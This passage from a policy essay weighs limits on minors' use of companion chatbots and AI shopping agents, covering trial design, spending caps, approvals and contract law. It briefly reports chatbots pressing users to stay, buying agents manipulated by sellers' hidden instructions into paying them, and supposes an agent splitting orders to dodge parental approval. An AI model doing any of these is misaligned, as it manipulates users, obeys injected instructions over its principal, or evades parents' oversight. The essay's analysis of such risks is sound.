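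However, relief after a chat does not show that the benefit lasts. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to emotional conversations had slightly worse emotional health after a month than those assigned to political ones. Support is also worth protecting only if it is safe, and the October 2026 tests of ChatGPT found many harmful answers. ITIF's argument is strong against an abrupt ban but much weaker against a limit that keeps crisis help available. It does not count against most rules on how chatbots behave, and ITIF favours rules on how they respond to suicidal children.

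ITIF objects to rules against sycophancy because the term is vague and people like agreeable chatbots. The term is vague, but lawmakers can define manipulative replies to a user's goodbye quite precisely, and the two people who coded such replies for De Freitas and colleagues almost always agreed. The second objection holds only if what people like in a first conversation is still good for them after a month, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives reason to doubt that.

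### Which restriction fits which harm

| Harm | Does it grow with minutes? | Best fit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or sexual replies | Only partly, since they can come at once | Duties on behaviour | High that minutes are the wrong target, moderate that duties would work |
| Emotional dependence | Probably, though no trial has tested it | Duties on behaviour, with a shrinking quota for users who have to stop | Moderate, because the trials enrolled adults |
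| Lost sleep | Yes, at night | A default curfew with crisis help, and phones outside the bedroom | Low |
| Lost company | Perhaps, for heavy users | A default daily quota that parents can change | Low |

An access ban makes most sense as a penalty for failing the behaviour tests. A regulator could let minors use any chatbot that keeps harmful replies and manipulative goodbyes below a set rate, and require all other chatbots to exclude minors. Companies that want young users would then have a reason to change their product. A set rate would also address the concern behind Governor Newsom's 2025 veto, because it does not demand a perfect record. A company that has to exclude minors could close the service to new young users first and give existing ones a few months to leave.

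### What a good trial would measure

A useful trial would recruit teenagers who already use companion chatbots, with their own and their parents' consent. The company that runs the chatbot could randomly assign accounts to one of four groups: no change, a night curfew with crisis help still available, a daily quota, or a chatbot that doesn't press users to stay and does less to build a relationship with them. Comparing the groups would show whether the time teenagers spend or the way the chatbot behaves matters more, which the existing studies of adults cannot show.

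The researchers should measure total phone use with the participants' permission, because the chatbot company's records wouldn't show when a child moved to another app or borrowed an account. They should also measure sleep with a wristband, since children's estimates are unreliable. Questionnaires could cover dependence, loneliness and time with friends. The trial should last at least six months, and the researchers should check on participants again after the limits end.

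The trial would not have to be huge. If teenagers' average nightly sleep varies with a standard deviation of an hour, about 250 participants per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 minutes:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (60 ÷ 15)² ≈ 251.

Detecting a 5-minute difference would take more than 2,200 participants per group. Separate results for lonely or distressed teenagers, whom a limit could help or harm the most, would also require more participants. An independent team should therefore watch for crises in every group, particularly at night, and stop any restriction that appears to cause them.

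## Would spending limits suit shopping by AI agents?

Shopping by AI agents puts a family's money at risk more than a child's time, so the spending caps, consent checks and refunds used for games are closer precedents than gaming curfews. But agents add a difficulty, because software may decide what to buy and how to split the order into payments.

### One purchase, step by step

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on 13 November 2026, lets AI agents pay for goods. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available first through dots, which Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) describes as OpenAI's always-on agents. Suppose a customer wants wireless headphones for under $150, an example that a Visa executive gave in June, according to Ortutay and Sweet's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*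 (2026). The purchase has seven steps:

1. **Request:** the customer tells the agent what to buy and sets the price limit.
2. **Search:** the agent looks through shops' websites and product listings.
3. **Choice:** the agent picks a pair, or offers a few for the customer to choose from.
4. **Authorisation:** the customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.
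5. **Payment:** the card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.
6. **Delivery:** the shop sends the headphones.
7. **Refund:** the shop handles returns, and the customer can still dispute an eligible charge through the card, for instance if the headphones are defective.

The fourth step may not last. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, after setting limits on spending, product categories or time periods. Some shopping tools already work this way. For its story *Your AI can shop for you*, the Utah broadcaster KSL tested an Amazon tool that could track a product's price and buy it once the price fell far enough. By contrast, Shopify, whose software runs many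 online shops, has a new checkout that lets an agent prepare a purchase for the buyer to approve, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*.

While a person approves every payment, the main question for a child-protection rule is whose face or fingerprint the phone accepts. Once an AI agent can pay without approval, limits set in advance are the only check before the money leaves the account.

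### Where age comes in

ChatGPT Wallet is open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers who are 18 or older and have an eligible American card. ChatGPT itself is open to teenagers, so a 15-year-old can ask it to find headphones, use it to choose a pair, and then buy them directly from the shop. The age limit only stops minors from letting the agent pay.

ChatGPT can change its estimate of a user's age and may move an adult into the teen version until they verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares the adult and teen settings for advertising, health records, web searches and other features, but has no entry on purchases.

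The later steps reveal little about the buyer's age. A face scan shows that the face matches one stored on the phone, but not that the person is an adult or owns the card. The card network checks whether the card is valid and whether the payment looks fraudulent. Visa (2026) promises spending limits, merchant categories and required approvals for agents' payments, but its announcement does not mention minors. Shopify's new checkout does not require the buyer to sign in, so the shop may have no account it could use to check the buyer's age. Couriers have no reason to check age when delivering most goods.

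A minor could therefore still buy through an agent in at least three ways:

- **A parent's logged-in account.** The child can search and fill a basket as the parent. A face scan then stops the purchase, unless the phone also recognises the child's face or fingerprint. If the parent has already delegated purchases up to some amount, the child may not meet a scan at all.
- **A teenager's own payment card.** Banks issue debit cards to teenagers, usually with a parent's involvement, and shops accept them like any other card. A teenager can give the number to an agent whose maker has no adults-only rule, or does not enforce one.
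- **A shared household assistant.** If a family lets an assistant reorder groceries on a parent's card, a ten-year-old can add sweets to the list by asking. The child has not borrowed an identity or lied about anything, so this is hardly circumvention in the usual sense.

In 2017 Amazon introduced logins that let 13- to 17-year-olds order on a parent's account. The parent could approve each order or set an amount per order below which no approval was needed. The same design could work for AI agents, but a limit per order doesn't cap total spending, and an agent could place many small orders quickly.

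### Errors and persuasion

OpenAI's previous shopping service, Instant Checkout, was prone to errors. Shops also disliked its 4% fee, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026. Ortutay and Sweet list the worries that banks and retailers have about its successors: a customer might overspend, the agent might buy the wrong item, or the customer might deny having authorised the purchase. The list doesn't show how often these problems occur.

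In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models buy from a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. All the models favoured products in the top row, although position was unrelated to quality. They avoided products marked as sponsored and preferred those that the shop endorsed. When a seller's AI made small changes to a product description to suit AI buyers, the seller's market share sometimes rose substantially.

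Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents bought from agents representing businesses. The buying agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better product did. The researchers also tried to manipulate the buyers with fake credentials and hidden instructions. Some models sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers, while others resisted.

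AI models have improved a great deal since then, so current agents probably make fewer of these mistakes, but sellers can use the newer models too. A child may also be less likely than an adult to notice that a pair of headphones is a poor choice, which would make an agent's mistakes more costly to families with young users, though this is a guess. Both experiments used only software buyers, so they provide no evidence on minors or on compulsive buying. An agent could encourage compulsive buying by making each purchase effortless, or reduce it by keeping the user away from shops' displays and countdown timers.

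### Whose contract it is

In most American states, a person under 18 can make a contract but can also cancel it, while an adult seller remains bound. A minor who cancels generally has to return whatever they still have from the purchase, and must pay a fair price for necessities such as food. States differ on how to treat a minor who pretended to be an adult.

In the California case *I.B. v. Facebook*, a mother let her son spend $20 on Facebook's game currency. Facebook kept the card details, and the boy made further purchases that cost her several hundred dollars, believing that he was spending virtual money. In 2012 a federal court refused to throw out the claim that minors could cancel such purchases. An agent with a stored card could put a family in the same position, since a child may not realise that a request such as "get me the blue one" will spend real money.

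In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allow software to form a contract for the person it acts for. An agent's order would therefore normally count as its user's order, and a 15-year-old user could presumably cancel it just as if they had placed it themselves. Courts have had little chance to confirm this, and three complications remain.

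**The account may be a parent's.** The shop will treat the parent as the buyer, while the parent will object that the child had no permission. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. But a charge counts as authorised if the person who made it appeared to have the holder's permission, and a parent who let a child use the family assistant for months may have created that appearance. Debit cards can leave families with less protection, because once a holder gives someone the card, federal rules treat that person's payments as authorised until the holder tells the bank otherwise. These rules assume that a person is using the card, so it is unclear how they apply when a parent authorises an agent and a child instructs it.

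**The agent may have misunderstood.** The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act can let a person undo a mistake they made while dealing with a shop's software if the software gave them no chance to correct it. It does not clearly cover mistakes by the buyer's own software. KSL reports that banks warn customers they may have to pay for misunderstandings by an agent they authorised. A minor who can cancel the whole contract would be better protected than an adult here, if the minor can show who placed the order.

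If a child cancels a purchase, the shop may already have sent goods that it cannot resell, and somebody has to bear the loss. The shop could blame the AI company, whose terms may exclude minors, or the parent who left the account open.

Better records would settle some of these disputes. A group of six banks wants each agent's purchase to come with an auditable record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). A request in a child's own words would be much better evidence than the time of a payment, but the record would also give a bank part of the child's conversation. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a record of each approval, which shows that somebody passed the scan on that phone. If the phone accepted the child's fingerprint as well as the parent's, the record could help the shop by wrongly suggesting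 that the parent approved the purchase.

### Why money is easier to limit than time

A child who reaches a time limit on one chatbot can open another for free, but getting around a spending limit requires another source of money. Card payments pass through a small number of companies, including American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which can see payments across many shops. Visa already enforces the limits on spending, shop categories and approvals that users set for their agents. A regulator that wanted the same controls for minors would have to persuade or compel a few large companies rather than thousands of app makers.

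Banks and sellers can act quickly against AI agents when they want to. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest American banks now block AI agents that try to log in with a customer's password. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) reports that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and that United Airlines said in November it would block them from booking tickets. The companies did not do this to protect children, and their interests will not always match those of families. A bank loses money when customers dispute payments, but it earns fees when a teenager spends too much on things that arrive as promised.

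Parents also have more control over money than over time. Most children cannot get a credit card, and a young child's money usually comes from a parent. A parent may not know that a child talks to a chatbot at night, but will probably see a $200 charge on the card statement. OpenAI's *Unrecognized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges*, a help page about the company's own fees, says that an unrecognized charge may come from a family member with access to the card.

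The control is incomplete because a teenager can buy a gift card with cash, receive money from friends through a payment app or earn wages. But each takes some effort, and the teenager can spend only what they have. A parent's credit card is the exception, because it may allow thousands of dollars of spending before anybody notices.

### A $40 cap and four $9 payments

Suppose a parent caps a 14-year-old's agent at $40 a month and requires approval for any payment above $10. The child asks for art supplies. The agent finds them for $36 and places four $9 orders, so none needs approval.

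| Payment | Total for the month | Approval if the rule counts each payment | Approval if the rule counts the month's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $9 | Not needed | Not needed |
| $9 | $18 | Not needed | Needed |
| $9 | $27 | Not needed | Needed |
| $9 | $36 | Not needed | Needed |

If the approval rule applies to each payment separately, an agent can split a $36 purchase into four $9 payments without the parent hearing about it. The cap would still block a fifth payment, which would bring the total to $45. Without the cap, the agent could make 20 such payments and spend $180 without asking. If the rule applies to the monthly total instead, the child can spend at most $10 a month without approval.

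An agent may split a purchase without trying to evade the rule, because the cheapest paint, brushes, paper and pencils were at four different shops. An agent that tries to finish a task without interrupting anyone could also learn that small orders are less likely to need approval. Sellers have a stronger motive to split purchases. If many families set the threshold at $10, a shop can sell a $36 set in four parts, each priced below the threshold.

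Systems that catch duplicate payments would not help. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, technical guidance for shops that sell through its agents, describes checkout requests that each carry a key. If a request arrives again with the same key, the shop must return the same result, so that a lost connection doesn't make a customer pay twice. Four separate orders would have four different keys, so the shop would correctly process all of them.

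Grouping everything that comes from one request would be convenient for parents, who could approve the $36 order once. But a child could make four requests, so the rule needs a running total as well. That total should cover every agent, shop and card the child uses. Otherwise a child with five shopping agents, each with its own $40 cap, could spend $200 a month, the same gap that China's gaming caps leave. A few smaller details matter too:

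- A cap that resets on the first of the month allows $40 on 31 January and another $40 the next day. Counting the previous 30 days prevents this.
- A $9 monthly subscription uses up only $9 of the cap when the child signs up, but costs $108 over a year. Any subscription should therefore need approval.
- If two agents check the balance at the same moment, both may conclude that there is enough money left. The system has to set the amount aside when an agent starts to pay.

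The simplest way to limit total spending is a prepaid card. A parent loads $40 each month, turns off overdrafts and automatic top-ups, and gives the agent no other card. The agent can't spend more than $40, however it splits the order. No company needs to know the child's age.

### Approvals, categories, curfews and refunds

Requiring a parent's approval for each purchase gives parents the most control and is the only limit that can stop a bad choice before the child pays. It works best for rare, expensive purchases. A parent who gets ten requests a week may start to approve them without looking, and a password that covers several purchases brings back the problem that led to the American cases against Apple and Google. The request should reach the parent's own phone and show the item, the shop, the full price and what the child asked for, so that the parent can see the mistake if the child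 asked for headphones under $50 and the agent chose a pair for $140.

Blocking categories of purchases is less reliable than it sounds because card networks generally classify shops, not products. Blocking gambling sites or liquor stores is straightforward, but blocking beer at a supermarket requires the agent or the shop to check each item in the basket. The categories most worth blocking for a minor are gift cards and game currency, because the cap does not count what is later bought with them.

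Curfews and time quotas make little sense for agents. A child can make a request at 4 p.m., and an agent watching for a price drop may complete the purchase at 3 a.m. A curfew would block that purchase without protecting anyone's sleep. A delay could be more useful. If the agent held any unapproved order until the next afternoon and then asked the child again, the child could cancel an impulse purchase at no cost. The delay would matter little for art supplies, though it would be a nuisance for a bus ticket.

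ChatGPT Wallet already bars minors, which is reasonable while the service is new. A permanent legal ban is less attractive, since a teenager who cannot have their own agent with a spending limit has more reason to use a parent's unlimited one.

Refund rights are still necessary because caps and approvals will sometimes fail. They should cover a child's purchases on an adult's account, without requiring proof that the child typed the order. A fair compromise would give families an automatic refund for the first such incident if they return the goods and turn on a cap. Shops would object to paying for parents' carelessness, so it would make sense for the AI company to pay if its agent ignored a limit or misread the request, and for the shop to pay if it sent the wrong item.

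A monthly cap on total spending, with approval for large or unusual purchases, is therefore the best of these restrictions for minors. I would be more confident in that ranking if anyone had tested it on families. No evidence yet shows how children behave when an agent does their shopping.

### Objections to caps and approvals

Like South Korea's optional gaming limits, caps and approvals depend on parents having time to set them up. Companies could reduce the burden by starting every minor's account with a modest cap that parents can raise, and by sending one monthly summary instead of frequent alerts. These measures do not help when a child uses a parent's account, so adults would also need an easy way to tell an assistant that children use it. The assistant could then ask for approval of anything not on the family's usual list.

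Older teenagers can object that they should learn to manage money, and that some of the money is theirs. A 17-year-old with a weekend job has a much better claim to spend $100 without asking than a 12-year-old with a parent's card. The cap could rise with age, as China's gaming caps do at 16. It could also apply only to payments the agent makes alone, so that teenagers could still buy things themselves. They could then easily avoid the cap, but having to visit the shop and pay would at least make them decide on the purchase. Parents of younger children would do better to put the cap on the card, where it covers purchases by both the agent and the child.

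The more difficult objection is monitoring, since a record of purchases can reveal a pregnancy test, a book about sexuality or a present for the parent reading it. Caps reveal less than approvals, because a cap requires only the amount, while a parent can't sensibly approve an item without seeing it. For older teenagers, a service could report the monthly total and show individual items only when a purchase exceeds the threshold. Some parents will want to see everything, and with a shared card they will see at least the names of the shops.

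### What a cap cannot prevent

A spending cap limits how much a family can lose, but an agent can still spend the money badly. A seller whose product description appeals to AI buyers can persuade an agent to pay $38 for something worth $10. OpenAI does not currently show advertisements to teenagers in ChatGPT, but agents still read product listings. Only rules on how agents choose, and on what sellers may do to influence them, would address such persuasion. A cap would not cure compulsive buying either. A teenager who has spent the month's $40 can keep asking the agent to search, compare and fill baskets for the next month.

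Age-restricted goods are a worse gap in spending limits, because many of them are cheap. A vape or a bottle of spirits can cost less than $40, and a child can buy either with a prepaid card. Agents also make it harder for shops to check age, since the order may come from an adult's account with a valid payment token and a genuine record of approval, none of which identifies the person who made the request. The safest rule would forbid agents to buy such goods for anyone unless the courier checks the ID of whoever opens the door. This would be slightly less convenient for adults, but it would still work when a child used a parent's account.
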